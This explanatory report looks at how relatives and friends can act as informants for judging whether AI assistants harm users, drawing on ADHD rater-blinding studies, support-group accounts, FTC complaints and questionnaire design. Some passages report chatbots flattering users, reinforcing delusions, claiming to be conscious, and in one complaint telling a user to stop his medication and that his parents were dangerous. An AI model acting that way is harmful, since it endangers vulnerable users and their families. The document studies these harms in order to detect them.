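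One contrary result comes from a questionnaire about each participant's spirituality, which the observer who knew the participant best also completed. These observers scored people on the high dose well above people on the low dose (88 against 76 out of 115, with standard support in both cases). But participants may have told these observers about their experiences.

### Telling observers their earlier scores

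In the follow-up interviews, the interviewer told observers what scores they had given before. This helps because few people remember whether they gave their brother a 6 or a 7 for patience five months ago, and an observer who has forgotten may change the number without having seen any change in him. Observers who know the old score can ask themselves whether he is more patient than he was.

It also makes the interviewer's interest in change obvious. An observer who knows that a friend joined a study to grow spiritually may feel that giving the same 6 again would be unkind. Another might stick to the old score to seem consistent, which would hide a real change. Either habit could distort the average in every group, but it would distort the comparison between groups only if observers' expectations differed between groups.

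That could have happened here. The interviewers told observers nothing about the participants, and the researchers concealed the dose from participants and guides. They also told participants that everyone would have at least one session with a moderately high or high dose. But participants could still talk to their friends, and the doses felt very different. At six months, 84% of people in each high-dose group ranked the sessions among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives, compared with 12% in the low-dose group.

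Support was even harder to conceal. People in the high-support group kept meeting their guides for months and attended a discussion group twice a month, and a husband or flatmate would notice the evenings out. So observers reported the clearest difference in the comparison where they were most likely to know that the participant was getting extra support. The high-support group also meditated about twice as much as the others, so its members may well have changed more. Asking observers at the end to guess the participant's treatment would have shown how much they knew.

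The telephone calls were very effective at keeping observers in the study. At six months, only seven of 225 planned ratings (3%) were missing, some because the observer had not been in contact with the participant. Such gaps are a small nuisance in a drug trial, but in a study of whether an assistant isolates people, an observer's loss of contact with the user may be the most important result, and recording it as missing data would discard it.

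### Raters who know about the treatment

Research on treatments for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) gives a better idea of how much it can matter that a rater knows the treatment. Parents usually rate the symptoms, and they often know which treatment their child received. *Nonpharmacological Interventions for ADHD* (Sonuga-Barke et al., 2013) combined 54 randomised trials of diets and psychological treatments and analysed them in two ways.

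The first analysis used ratings from the person closest to the treatment, such as a parent who had attended a course on managing their child's behaviour. The second used only ratings from people who were "probably blinded", meaning unlikely to know which children had received the treatment. For a treatment at home, that might be a teacher or an independent observer. In a trial with a placebo, parents could count as blinded too.

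Ratings from the closest raters showed that every type of treatment reduced symptoms significantly, the psychological ones by 0.40 to 0.64 standard deviations compared with the control groups. Ratings from probably blinded raters showed no significant effect for any of the psychological treatments. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues say it is natural for parents who have put a lot of time and effort into a treatment to overrate its benefits.

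Later analyses found similar gaps. One of the treatments, neurofeedback, shows children their own brain activity on a screen so that they can learn to control it. Westwood, Aggensteiner and colleagues, in *Neurofeedback for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, give the results of two earlier rounds of analysis before presenting their own. *Cognitive Training for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* covers 16 trials of exercises for skills such as working memory. These are the reductions in symptoms, in standard deviations:

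| Treatment | Raters closest to the treatment | Probably blinded raters |
|---|---|---|
| Neurofeedback, 2013 analysis | 0.59 | 0.29 (not significant) |
| Neurofeedback, 2016 analysis | 0.26 to 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.17 (not significant) |
| Cognitive training | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The newest neurofeedback analysis, by Westwood and colleagues, had far more data from blinded raters (20 trials with 1,207 participants) and found an effect of 0.04, which is practically zero. They did find a small benefit (0.21) in trials that used well-established training methods, but doubt it is large enough to help patients. Parents in the early trials probably sincerely believed their children had improved, but on average they seem to have been largely wrong.

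Blinding may not explain the whole gap. Teachers and parents see children in different settings, so a treatment that worked only at home would produce the same gap. The two columns also come from partly different sets of trials, because only 54% of the psychological trials in the 2013 analysis had a probably blinded rating.

Other results suggest that blinded raters can notice change. In the 2013 analysis, removing artificial food colours from children's diets reduced symptoms by 0.42 according to probably blinded raters, most of them teachers. Many of the children, however, had been chosen because they seemed sensitive to certain foods. Fatty acid supplements had a smaller effect of 0.16, which was also significant.

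*The management of ADHD in children and adolescents*, a review by a European group of ADHD specialists, reports that after parents were trained, blinded raters also saw less defiant behaviour in the children, but no improvement in the main symptoms of ADHD. A pooled analysis of 32 trials of behavioural treatments found an effect on conduct problems of 0.31 with probably blinded raters, slightly more than the 0.26 with the closest raters. Knowing about the treatment may have made so little difference because defiance is hard to overlook.

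Informants in a study of AI assistants may be biased in the opposite direction from these parents, who hoped for improvement. A wife who knows that her husband has the version suspected of causing harm may expect to see harm.

A developer can blind informants more easily when comparing two versions of an assistant than when comparing people who use an assistant with people who don't. In the latter case, informants in the same household will usually know who uses the assistant, and their ratings deserve the same suspicion as those of the parents who had taken the courses. Blinding could still fail with two versions if they feel different to use. For example, a man whose assistant has suddenly stopped praising his business plan may well complain about it to his wife.

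## What families have reported about chatbot users

In the trials, researchers asked friends and relatives a list of questions. Families have also reported harm from chatbots unprompted, to support groups, regulators and psychiatrists. These reports mostly come from people who already believe that a chatbot was to blame, so they are less reliable than answers to a planned questionnaire. But unlike the ratings of PEACH, they concern modern AI assistants.

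### The Human Line Project

Etienne Brisson, a Canadian business coach, helped found a support group called the Human Line Project after a relative became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and spent three weeks in hospital involuntarily, according to Michigan Public (2026). He searched Reddit for similar stories and invited people to describe theirs in an online form. In the first week he messaged about 25 people and got about 10 replies, six of which involved deaths or hospitalisations, he told WAER (2026). We can't generalise from that proportion to all chatbot users, because Brisson was looking for experiences like his relative's, and the people who'd had the worst ones probably had the most reason to answer.

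In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed the responses the group received through its website between August 2025 and early February 2026. The group received 137 first-hand responses, from people describing harm to themselves, and 100 second-hand ones. The researchers removed blank responses, duplicates and those with too little detail, which left 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts. Parents, siblings and other first-degree relatives wrote 40 of the second-hand accounts, partners wrote 27 and friends eight. The rest came from ex-partners, in-laws and others.

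Brisson co-authored the study and supplied the data, but researchers at King's College London coded and analyzed it without him. Two raters with clinical experience read each account and marked each feature, such as delusions or job loss, as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third rater settled disagreements. The published percentages count only "present", so a figure of 4% means that 4% of accounts clearly described the feature. The other 96% of people may or may not have had it.

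The two raters agreed about delusions in 70.8% of the 185 accounts, a kappa of 0.52 after correcting for chance agreement. Short accounts often left out how firmly the person held a belief or whether they had ever tested it against reality, and a clinician needs to know both. Concrete events were easier to code, with a kappa of 0.74 for hospital admission and 0.80 for loss of sleep. Kappa was only 0.44 for whether the chatbot had encouraged harm.

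With the third rater's decisions included, 102 accounts described delusions. More than half of these accounts involved grandiose beliefs, and nearly half involved a belief that the AI was conscious.

### How the two kinds of account differ

Relatives and users described noticeably different problems:

| Feature | First-hand accounts | Second-hand accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
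| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Belief that the AI is conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% |
| Compulsive use | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Depression | 10.5% | 2.2% |
| Harm encouraged by the chatbot | 21.1% | 1.1% |

At first sight, the reports strongly support the idea that other people see conduct while users know their own inner states. Relatives mentioned isolation and broken relationships far more often than users did, and users were more likely to mention depression. Grandiose beliefs also fit this pattern, appearing in 45.6% of second-hand accounts and 20.0% of first-hand ones.

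Morrin and colleagues found that relatives mentioned intensive chatbot use about twice as often as users did (31.1% against 14.7%), but users mentioned compulsive use almost five times as often as relatives. They coded use as intensive if it filled most waking hours or involved repeated sessions that lasted at least eight hours or ran overnight. They coded it as compulsive if the person had trouble controlling it and either put it before other activities or continued despite knowing it did harm. The difference fits what relatives can observe, since they can see how long someone spends with a chatbot but can't easily tell whether that person is trying to stop.

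Other features fit less well. Users and relatives mentioned anxiety at similar rates (10.5% and 12.2%), although people should know their own anxiety better than their relatives do. Users mentioned loss of sleep slightly more often than relatives did, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

### What Human Line asked each group

The comparison has a serious flaw, because the two groups filled in different forms. Both forms had a list of harms with a box for isolation, so users did have a chance to report it. But only relatives also got a separate question about whether the person had isolated themselves or stopped engaging in real-world relationships. Other subjects differed too:

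| Subject | Form for users | Form for relatives and friends |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A box in the list of harms | The same box and a direct question |
| AI consciousness | Whether the chatbot had said it was alive or conscious | Whether the person had said that the chatbot was |
| The chatbot's replies | How it responded, and when the conversation seemed to change | No question |
| Main open question | The user's emotional connection with the AI, and how it made them feel | How the person's behaviour or emotions changed |
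| Earlier illness | An open question | No question |

People mention a problem more often when someone asks about it, so part of the gap in reported isolation is suspect, though the percentages don't show how much. A fairer comparison would count only answers to the checkbox that appeared on both forms.

The gap in beliefs about AI consciousness has the same weakness. The chatbot had claimed to be conscious in 29.5% of first-hand accounts, but Human Line never asked those users whether they had believed it. The difference in reports of the chatbot encouraging harm may also come from the forms, since only the form for users had a question about the chatbot's replies. Relatives probably wouldn't have had much to say about the replies anyway, as most people don't read each other's chats.

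Neither form had a direct question about loss of insight, grandiose beliefs, hours of use or depression, which makes those differences more convincing. But in the main open questions, Human Line invited users to write about feelings and relatives to write about changes. One person filling in both forms about the same episode might well have given accounts that differed in much the same way.

The founder's experience may have influenced the questions. The Logic reports that Brisson's view of chatbots comes almost entirely from what happened to his relative, and that he thinks they work to isolate users from the people who love them. Someone who believed that might naturally ask families about isolation directly. That is a sensible way to find out what families need, but it makes the 84.4% a poor estimate of how much more relatives notice.

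### Loss of insight

A person loses insight when they can no longer recognise that their beliefs or behaviour have become disordered. Morrin and colleagues point out that this is common during acute delusional episodes and may stop people from reporting their own delusions. The wife of the man with the business plan might fill in a form about harm from AI, but he never would, because he doesn't think he has been harmed.

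Users who described losing insight had presumably regained some of it, since they were writing to a support group about harm from a chatbot. A survey of the same people during the episode would probably have found many of them feeling well. The first-hand figure of 22.1% therefore makes self-report look better than it would be for a developer trying to detect harm as it happens. Relatives seem to have written earlier in the episode, since 26.7% of their accounts described ongoing symptoms, compared with 6.3% of users' accounts.

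Relatives also described delusions more often (62.2% against 48.4%), and people with delusions often lack insight, which could explain some of the gap in reported loss of insight. It doesn't seem to explain all of it, because second-hand accounts described loss of insight almost as often as delusions (54 and 56 accounts), while first-hand accounts described it less than half as often as delusions (21 and 46).

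This is the best evidence in the collection for asking someone other than the user, but the clinicians heard only one side. A husband who refuses to discuss his theory with his wife may have lost touch with reality, or he may be tired of arguing about it, and nobody interviewed him to find out. Raters also agreed only moderately on loss of insight (kappa = 0.58).

### Different people, and perhaps worse cases

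Earlier studies of disagreement compared two reports about the same person, but here the first-hand and second-hand accounts describe different people. The gaps in the table could therefore arise even if users and relatives notice the same things, because the people relatives wrote about may have been in more trouble.

Divorce appeared in 11 second-hand accounts and loss of child custody in five. No first-hand account mentioned either, although the forms for both kinds of account had boxes for them. Partners and ex-partners wrote a third of the second-hand accounts, and partners whose marriages have survived are presumably less likely to look for a support group, so these accounts may overrepresent divorce.

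Hospital records would be a better guide to severity than relationship breakdown, and the closest equivalent in the accounts is mentions of hospital admission, which were almost equally common in both groups. Admissions appeared in 20.0% of first-hand accounts and 22.2% of second-hand ones, and involuntary admissions in 8.4% and 8.9%. These figures should differ more if relatives had reported only the most severe cases. But the users' form mentioned hospitalisation twice, which may have raised their figure a little, and people who don't think they are ill tend to avoid hospitals. Severity probably explains some of the gap in isolation and relationship breakdown but not most of it, and the direct question about isolation seems to be the bigger problem.

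Screening could also have affected the results. Morrin and colleagues removed 31% of the first-hand responses but only 10% of the second-hand ones. If some users wrote too little because they were still unwell, the remaining first-hand accounts overrepresent people well enough to explain what happened.

### Deaths

Four of the second-hand accounts described a death by suicide. A system that relied only on users' reports would have missed all four, because users cannot report their own deaths. Developers can therefore learn about a user's death, the most serious harm an assistant could contribute to, only from other people or from their own records.

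Families who report a death may still know very little about the chatbot's part in it, as Sophie Rottenberg's parents did at first. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025), by a member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, describes the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who left no note but did leave a long series of conversations with ChatGPT. Without logs like these, a mother could report that her son had died and had been withdrawn for months, but she might never connect either fact with a chatbot, and the Human Line Project would then not hear of his death.

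### When the harm began

Relatives were more useful than users for dating the harm. The month of onset was available for 53 of the 90 second-hand accounts (59%) but only 33 of the 95 first-hand ones (35%). How long the symptoms lasted was available for 67 second-hand accounts and 17 first-hand ones. However, how long the person had used the chatbot was available for 59 first-hand accounts and only five second-hand ones.

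The wording of the forms is also part of the reason. Human Line asked relatives when "this" had happened, but asked users in a single question when they had used the chatbot and when it had happened, and many people answer only half of a double question. Relatives' answers about when it happened are still the more useful half for a developer, because its own records don't show when a user stopped sleeping.

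Most of the dated cases began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update and ChatGPT gained memory across chats, though they accept that the pattern may only reflect growing use. The update is a weak explanation. OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days, so it can't easily account for harm that began in August. At least one family had also noticed a similar problem before the update. A mother in Utah complained to the FTC in March about her son's delusions and ChatGPT.

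The survey's dates alone could have produced much of the cluster. Suppose that harm began at a constant rate throughout 2024 and 2025, and that everyone who reported it did so three to nine months after it began, with every delay in that range equally likely. A form open from August to January would then get 64% of its cases from harm that began between April and September 2025, and almost none from harm that began later. People harmed early in 2024 would have stopped looking for somewhere to report it before the form existed, and people harmed in December 2025 wouldn't have reported it yet. This range of delays is hypothetical, but some delay is certain, because families need time to notice a problem, connect it with a chatbot and find the group.

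A stronger test would compare cases across chatbots. About two-thirds of the accounts involved ChatGPT, and a change to ChatGPT shouldn't affect people who used only Replika or Character.AI. If those people's cases peaked in the same months, something else would have to be the cause, such as news coverage or the timing of the survey. The collection has too few dated accounts about other chatbots to make this comparison, but a developer that kept a reporting form open permanently could make it after every update.

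### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

Anyone in the United States can complain to the FTC about a company. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* describes 93 complaints about ChatGPT that the outlet obtained, covering roughly a year up to the summer of 2025. Some were about cancelling subscriptions or fake ChatGPT sites, and one customer had followed bad advice on feeding a puppy. Gizmodo printed eight of the complaints, most of them about psychological harm. Only one of the eight, from Utah, came from a relative.

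According to that complaint, ChatGPT was telling the woman's son not to take his prescribed medication and saying that his parents were dangerous. She had not contacted OpenAI because she couldn't find a phone number. The FTC removes names from complaints before releasing them, so Gizmodo couldn't check her story or any of the others. But her complaint is a useful example of what a relative can add, because she recognised her son's state as a breakdown and knew that he had medication to take.

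The Utah mother's worry was unmistakable, but a clerk sorting complaints by subject might reasonably file a first-hand complaint from North Carolina under intellectual property. The writer said that over about 18 days of work on an AI platform, a company had stolen more than 240 of their inventions, along with their "soulprint", and asked for an immediate consultation about theft of intellectual property. It would be wrong to diagnose the writer from a complaint form. Other first-hand writers described psychological harm clearly. One in Virginia had spent more than 24 hours awake in fear of assassination and now blamed ChatGPT for "false perceptions" of danger.

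Complaints to a regulator are a limited source of family reports. The FTC's database held about 200 complaints against major AI companies, including xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*. The article's headline lists deceptive practices, poor service and sexual content. Most people who are frightened about a son or a husband probably don't think of the problem as a consumer issue.

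### Letters to a psychiatrist and hospital notes

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, has received many messages from chatbot users and "especially from their relatives", according to the university's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. The messages came after he warned in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to them. PsyPost reports that there were no verified cases at the time, so he had to illustrate the danger with imagined ones.

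The letters to Østergaard were useful as an early warning that a hypothetical problem might be real, but they can't show much more. People wrote to him because he had publicly predicted the problem, so the stories he received would naturally agree with him. He says he is quite certain that chatbots can cause delusions, but that his opinion is uninteresting until someone tests it. He has called for case reports by clinicians, interviews with patients, and experiments on volunteers. Interviews with relatives would be a sensible addition, since relatives had been writing to him.

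Østergaard's group has also searched patients' records, which don't depend on anyone deciding to write in. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, the group looked for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" in the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region. Chatbot use appeared to have made 38 patients' illness worse, most often by worsening their delusions. Some other patients seemed to have used chatbots constructively, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. The records are a useful check on the Human Line accounts, which were collected through a form about harm and so leave out good experiences.

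A case could appear in these records only if the patient or someone else mentioned a chatbot and a member of staff wrote it down. Østergaard thinks there are far more cases than his group found. He also attributes part of the rise in such notes to staff becoming more aware of the technology, which is another reason to be careful with the cluster in mid-2025. Families read the news too, so a father who has read about chatbot delusions may connect his daughter's behaviour with a chatbot when a year earlier he would have blamed stress.

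### A signal is not a rate

Morrin and colleagues describe their results as preliminary signal detection. Drug regulators similarly use runs of unusual, unsolicited reports of side effects to decide what to investigate. They then need other studies to find out how common the problem is and whether the drug causes it.

The Human Line Project's accounts can't show how often chatbots harm users, because the group doesn't know how many people were harmed or how many could have been. Dividing its 185 accounts by ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would give a tiny, meaningless number, since most families have never heard of the group. The percentages within the collection can't show this either. Delusions appeared in 55.1% of accounts, but those accounts came from people who reported harm to a support group whose founder was looking for cases like his relative's.

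OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, converts this to 560,000 people a week and cautions that automated analysis may affect the estimate's validity. The 38 out of 54,000 Danish patients also come to 0.07%, but this is a coincidence, because the two figures measure different things. OpenAI's software looked for signs of illness in what users typed, whether or not the chatbot had contributed to it, while the Danish researchers looked for harm from chatbots in notes by staff who didn't routinely ask about them.

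Finding out whether a chatbot caused the illness is harder still. If one in 10,000 of 900 million users developed psychosis each year for reasons unconnected with AI, that would be 90,000 people. Many of them would have been talking to a chatbot as they became ill, and some of their families would sincerely blame it. Mania can also make people sleep less and talk more, so a man early in an episode may start spending his nights with ChatGPT because he is already unwell. His sister would notice the late-night chats and the strange ideas at the same time, and she couldn't tell which had started first.

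Conversation logs can sometimes help with that. The first-hand form had a question about screenshots or other records, but the second-hand form didn't. SPIRALS, a research project at Stanford University, invites people who have had a harmful experience with a chatbot to describe it and, if they wish, share the transcripts. Researchers can use dated messages to check whether a delusion appeared first in the user's words or the chatbot's. If the user agreed, adding a relative's account of when the user's behaviour changed would make that comparison considerably more informative.

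### From reports to tests

A developer can build a test from a single well-described case, even when the case proves nothing about causes or rates. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, started with 18 reported cases of severe harm, three for each of six problems, including psychosis, suicide and addiction. They varied the person's age, sex and income and the details of the situation to produce 2,160 scenarios, then ran each scenario as a conversation with four language models, including GPT-5.

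Another model rated 37% of the graded replies as likely to make the situation worse. This figure doesn't estimate what happens to real users, because a language model generated the scenarios and the grading model received each reply without the preceding conversation. But the method lets developers test for failures they hadn't thought of until a family described them, and repeat the same test on every later model.

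Accounts from families can also suggest what to ask other families. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article by Morrin and others, lists less obvious harms that can occur even when a chatbot writes nothing openly unsafe, and that may come before a more serious crisis: compulsive use, disrupted sleep, withdrawal from other people, and a narrowing of attention around the chatbot. Someone who lives with the user could notice the lost sleep and the withdrawal without reading any messages, well before the situation was bad enough for them to look for a support group.

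## Choosing informants and writing the questions

Relatives who contact a support group have usually decided already that a chatbot is to blame. To hear from relatives earlier, a developer would have to recruit them before anything goes wrong and ask about things they can observe.

### How many people to ask

Connelly and Ones's figure of five to ten raters per person applies when a study needs a dependable score for each individual. A developer comparing two versions of an assistant needs only a dependable average for each group, which takes far fewer informants per user.

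Suppose that two informants' ratings of the same user correlate .3. This is close to what Zola, Condon and Revelle (2021), in *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample*, found for the main personality traits (.29 to .35). If ratings have a variance of 1, then about 0.3 of it comes from differences between users that informants agree on, and 0.7 is peculiar to the informant. With *n* users and *k* informants for each, the variance of the group's average is:

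(0.3 + 0.7 ÷ *k*) ÷ *n*

A developer that can afford 1,000 questionnaires should therefore survey one informant for each of 1,000 users, which gives a variance of 0.0010, rather than two informants for each of 500 users, which gives 0.0013. But if users are harder to recruit than informants, adding a second informant for every user improves precision as much as recruiting 54% more users would.

Asking more than one person also helps because some informants will drop out and nobody sees the user in every setting. A sensible plan is to ask each user for three names and hope to keep two. Making informants optional would bring in far fewer. When Zola and colleagues let people taking an online personality survey invite informants if they wished, they received informant reports on 921 people, compared with more than 158,000 self-reports.

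### Which people to ask

Companies testing medicines sometimes rely on reports from patients' families. *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, suggests that companies consider setting a minimum amount of regular contact between the observer and the patient. For an evaluation of an assistant, the minimum might be that the informant talks with the user twice a week.

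A developer should apply that rule only when users join the study. Suppose a woman reporting on her brother used to phone him every day, but by June hears from him once a month. If the developer checked for minimum contact before every questionnaire, it would remove her just when she had a change to report.

The FDA also recommends keeping the same observer throughout a trial where possible. If a strict father answers in January and a more lenient aunt answers in June, the user will seem to have improved even if nothing has changed.

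Intimacy matters more than contact for judging someone's personality, but a developer probably doesn't need to ask for a user's closest friend. Connelly and Ones compared studies that asked for a best or close friend with studies that asked for any friend, and found that the friends' ratings matched people's self-ratings no better in the first group. They suspect that people name their closest friends even when asked for any friend.

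Informants are more useful if they come from different settings. Someone at home can see late nights and missed meals, a friend can see whether the user still turns up to social plans, and a colleague can see how the user works. Connelly and Ones found that other people's ratings of conscientiousness, mostly from colleagues, predicted job performance better than self-ratings did (.29 against .20). They also describe a separate study of 97 people in which friends' ratings predicted job performance better than self-ratings. A friend could therefore stand in for a colleague if a user doesn't want anyone at work involved.

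Letting users choose their own informants causes a bigger problem, because it seems that almost anyone can find somebody who will describe them favorably. For *The letter of recommendation effect in informant ratings of personality*, researchers asked 90 people to name someone they disliked, then asked the disliked people to choose their own informants. Those informants liked them very much and described them very positively.

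The same research found that informants described people they liked as more similar to one another. Generous ratings can therefore hide a difference between two versions of an assistant, even if informants are equally generous in both groups. If nearly every friend rates the user 6 out of 7 for patience, a version that makes users less patient may barely lower the average.

A developer can limit this by asking for people by role, such as "someone you live with" and "someone you have worked with this month". It could also ask for six names and pick two at random. It should collect the names before assigning anyone a version, so that the assistant can't influence the choice. These steps won't produce informants who dislike the user, and a random pick may miss the person who knows most.

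### Users with nobody to name

Some users will have no one to suggest, and they may be the people an assistant could harm most. But an isolated user may still live with someone who could be an informant. *Social isolation, loneliness and their relationships with depressive symptoms*, a survey of 1,919 adults in Singapore, classed 504 as isolated, but only 5% of the whole sample lived alone. Even if everyone who lived alone was isolated, about 400 of the 504 lived with someone.

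*Social isolation, regardless of living alone, is associated with mortality* reports a similar proportion among 1,106 older adults in Japan. Of the 243 who were isolated, 193 lived with someone. The proportion will be lower in countries where more people live alone, and a flatmate may know very little about the user. But a developer that asks only for friends would miss the informants many isolated users live with.

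The other 50 isolated people in the Japanese study lived alone, and they tended to have more depressive symptoms. Leaving out such a small group can badly distort a result. If 100 of 1,000 users have nobody to name, and an assistant harms 20% of them but only 2% of everyone else, the true rate of harm is 38 in 1,000, or 3.8%. A study that relied on informants would report 2%, however good its questions were.

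A developer could reduce the gap by accepting less obvious informants who could answer a few of the questions, such as a neighbour, a support worker or someone the user plays online games with every night. The developer could also offer these users an interview with a clinician, since Korean pupils interviewed privately revealed gaming problems that they had not reported on a questionnaire.

Evaluators should also keep users without informants in the study, compare these users' own answers and usage across versions of the assistant, and publish how many users had no informant. The number of people each user can name is worth recording as an outcome, because someone who could name three in January and only one in June may have become more isolated, whatever the remaining informant says.

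### Observer-reported outcomes

The FDA's guidance includes a category that suits informants well, the observer-reported outcome. This is a report of signs, events or behaviour by someone who sees the patient in daily life and is not a health professional. It requires no medical judgement.

The FDA contrasts this with a proxy report, in which someone answers as if they were the patient, and it strongly discourages proxy reports. A parent can report how often a child scratches but shouldn't rate how bad the itch is, because only the child knows that. Similarly, a caregiver can report how often someone did household chores in the past week but shouldn't rate how tired they were.

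This guidance isn't binding even on drug companies, and it covers medical products, which normally don't include general-purpose assistants. It also treats patients' own reports as the best source for feelings and everyday functioning when patients can give them reliably. FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development Guidance Public Workshop* (2018), an earlier discussion document, lists factors to consider when deciding whether patients can do so. Most of these, such as age and reading ability, won't prevent the typical user of an assistant from reporting reliably, but the list also includes insight, which users with delusions often lack.

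The ban on proxy reports is stricter than the evidence justifies, because relatives' ratings of how much someone worries partly match the person's own. However, Connelly and Ones cite two studies in which people's own ratings matched daily logs of their emotions better than other people's ratings of them did. A developer should therefore ask the user about loneliness and ask the informant whether the user has been spending time with other people.

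### Rules for the questions

Much disagreement between informants and users comes from the questions. Connelly and Ones describe a study in which researchers interviewed married couples about items the spouses had answered differently. The spouses had most often understood the item differently or thought of different occasions, and had almost never faked their answers.

Asking about countable acts on particular days should reduce both problems. A wife who is asked "Is he irritable?" has to decide what counts as irritable and which month to think about. She has much less to decide if the question is "On how many of the past 14 days did he speak angrily to someone?" Asking this way should also reduce the effect of how much the informant likes the person. In the letter-of-recommendation research, that effect varied with how strongly an item implied praise or blame.

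The FDA advises choosing a recall period short enough for people to remember accurately, but not so short that they have to fill in forms too often. Two weeks is a reasonable compromise for evaluating an assistant, because a friend who sees the user only at weekends would have little to report after one week. If the developer wants to cover a whole month, it can combine reports from several short periods instead of asking people to remember 30 days.

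Each question should cover one thing. A father can't give a clear answer about whether his daughter has been "irritable or withdrawn" if she has been only one of them. The Human Line Project made this mistake when it asked users a double question about dates. The answer options also shouldn't overlap, as "1 to 3 days" and "3 to 5 days" do.

Informants need a way to say that they cannot tell, but an online survey can prevent this by requiring a substantive answer to every question. *MindHike, a Digital Coaching Application to Promote Self-Control* (Allemand, Keller and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan to collect reports from users of a coaching app and from observers. To reduce missing data, the researchers chose a survey platform that can require an answer before the respondent continues. If a colleague has to report a user's late nights but doesn't know about them, he will either guess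 or enter zero, and the developer will mistake the zero for a good result. Requiring an answer is harmless if "cannot tell" is one of the choices.

The questions should ask about benefits as much as harms. A form that asks only about anger, lost sleep and cancelled plans can't show that an assistant has made someone more patient or sociable. Informants can also tell from such a form what the developer is worried about, and they may start looking for it.

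### Asking about the person or about the assistant

A developer could ask about the same problem in several ways:

| Wording | What the informant has to do |
|---|---|
| On how many of the past 14 days did Sam speak angrily to someone? | Remember recent events |
| Is Sam more or less patient than on 1 March? | Compare Sam now with Sam then |
| Is Sam more or less patient since starting to use the assistant? | Make the same comparison while thinking about AI |
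| Has the assistant made Sam less patient? | Decide what caused a change |

The last question resembles a proxy report, because it asks for something the informant can't observe. Sam's wife may have seen him lose his temper, but she hasn't seen what he would have been like without the assistant, so she can only answer based on what she thinks of AI.

Suppose an assistant has no effect on anyone, and a developer asks 1,000 partners of users whether it has made the user worse. If 300 of the partners dislike AI and half of them say yes, and 5% of the other 700 also say yes, then 185 partners will blame the assistant for harm it did not cause. Partners who are enthusiastic about AI could make the opposite error by crediting the assistant with a promotion the user would have got anyway.

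Random assignment would put a similar share of sceptics in each group, so a comparison of two versions might still be valid with this question, although the informants' opinions would make it less precise. But the figure of 185 in 1,000 would be misleading if anyone published it alone.

Even mentioning the assistant can influence answers. The FDA's example of a question about overall change asks patients how they have been since they started taking the study medication, with answers from "much better" to "much worse". That works acceptably in a trial where nobody knows who has the real drug. In a study of an assistant, similar wording would encourage a partner to link whatever has happened since to AI. Asking about change since a calendar date avoids this.

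Informants may also misremember how the user used to be, so the developer should rely mainly on asking the same questions about recent behaviour in each round and comparing the answers, with one question about overall change as a check. Questions about what informants think of AI, or whether they know that the user has an assistant, should come at the end of the final questionnaire, because informants who were asked them in the first round would have AI in mind in every later one.

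### An example questionnaire

The untested questionnaire below illustrates these rules. Sam is the user and Alex is the informant. Except in the last row, Alex's questions begin "Based on what you saw or heard yourself, on how many of the past 14 days did Sam…" and Sam's begin "On how many of the past 14 days did you…". Both can answer "cannot tell" to any question.

| | Alex's version | Sam's version |
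|---|---|---|
| 1 | see or speak to you? | see or speak to Alex? |
| 2 | spend time in person with someone from outside the household? | spend time in person with someone from outside the household? |
| 3 | cancel a plan with other people? | cancel a plan with other people? |
| 4 | stay up past 1 a.m.? | stay up past 1 a.m.? |
| 5 | speak angrily to someone? | speak angrily to someone? |
| 6 | laugh with someone? | laugh with someone? |
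| 7 | do a household chore, such as laundry? | do a household chore, such as laundry? |
| 8 | use a phone or computer during a meal with other people? | use a phone or computer during a meal with other people? |
| 9 | describe one of Sam's own ideas as world-changing? | describe one of your own ideas as world-changing? |
| 10 | Compared with 1 March, how is Sam getting on overall? (much better, a little better, about the same, a little worse, much worse) | Compared with 1 March, how are you getting on overall? (same answers) |

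The question about contact lets evaluators read the other answers as a share of the days the informant saw Sam. A colleague who saw Sam on eight days and heard him laugh on four reports the same rate as a partner who saw him on 14 days and heard him laugh on seven. Asking about contact can also show that Sam and Alex are seeing less of each other.

People can answer the question about world-changing ideas without recognizing that they have a problem. The man with the business plan would deny having delusions, but he might readily report that he had described his idea as world-changing on all 14 days. Asking people what they did, instead of what is wrong with them, may improve self-reports too. Some users will have excellent ideas, so one person's answer means little, but a difference in answers between versions of the assistant means more.

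The questions leave out two important harms. Informants can't report suicidal thoughts that a user has hidden from them, so developers need other methods to find these. Declining skill is also hard to ask about in general terms. Zola and colleagues found no significant agreement between informants about how intelligent someone was, so a test of the user's unaided work would be more useful.

Adding the answers into a single score without a good reason would be a mistake. The FDA distinguishes between questions that reflect one thing, such as several about walking and climbing stairs, and questions that together make up a broader idea, such as washing, dressing and eating. The example set of questions is of the second kind, so its answers needn't rise and fall together. A total could also hide a real effect. If an assistant made users calmer but kept them up at night, the two changes might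 cancel out.

### Testing the questionnaire

Before using the questionnaire, the developer should ask a small group of informants to explain how they understood each question. The FDA calls these cognitive interviews and wants them to include people with a range of reading and number skills. The interviews might show that some people count a sarcastic remark as speaking angrily, while others count only shouting.

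The next step is to give the same informants the questionnaire twice while the users' lives are stable. The gap should be long enough for informants to forget their answers but too short for the user to have changed much. The example asks about 14 days, so a gap of two weeks is better than one week. With a one-week gap, half the days in each questionnaire would also be in the other, which would make the answers look too consistent.

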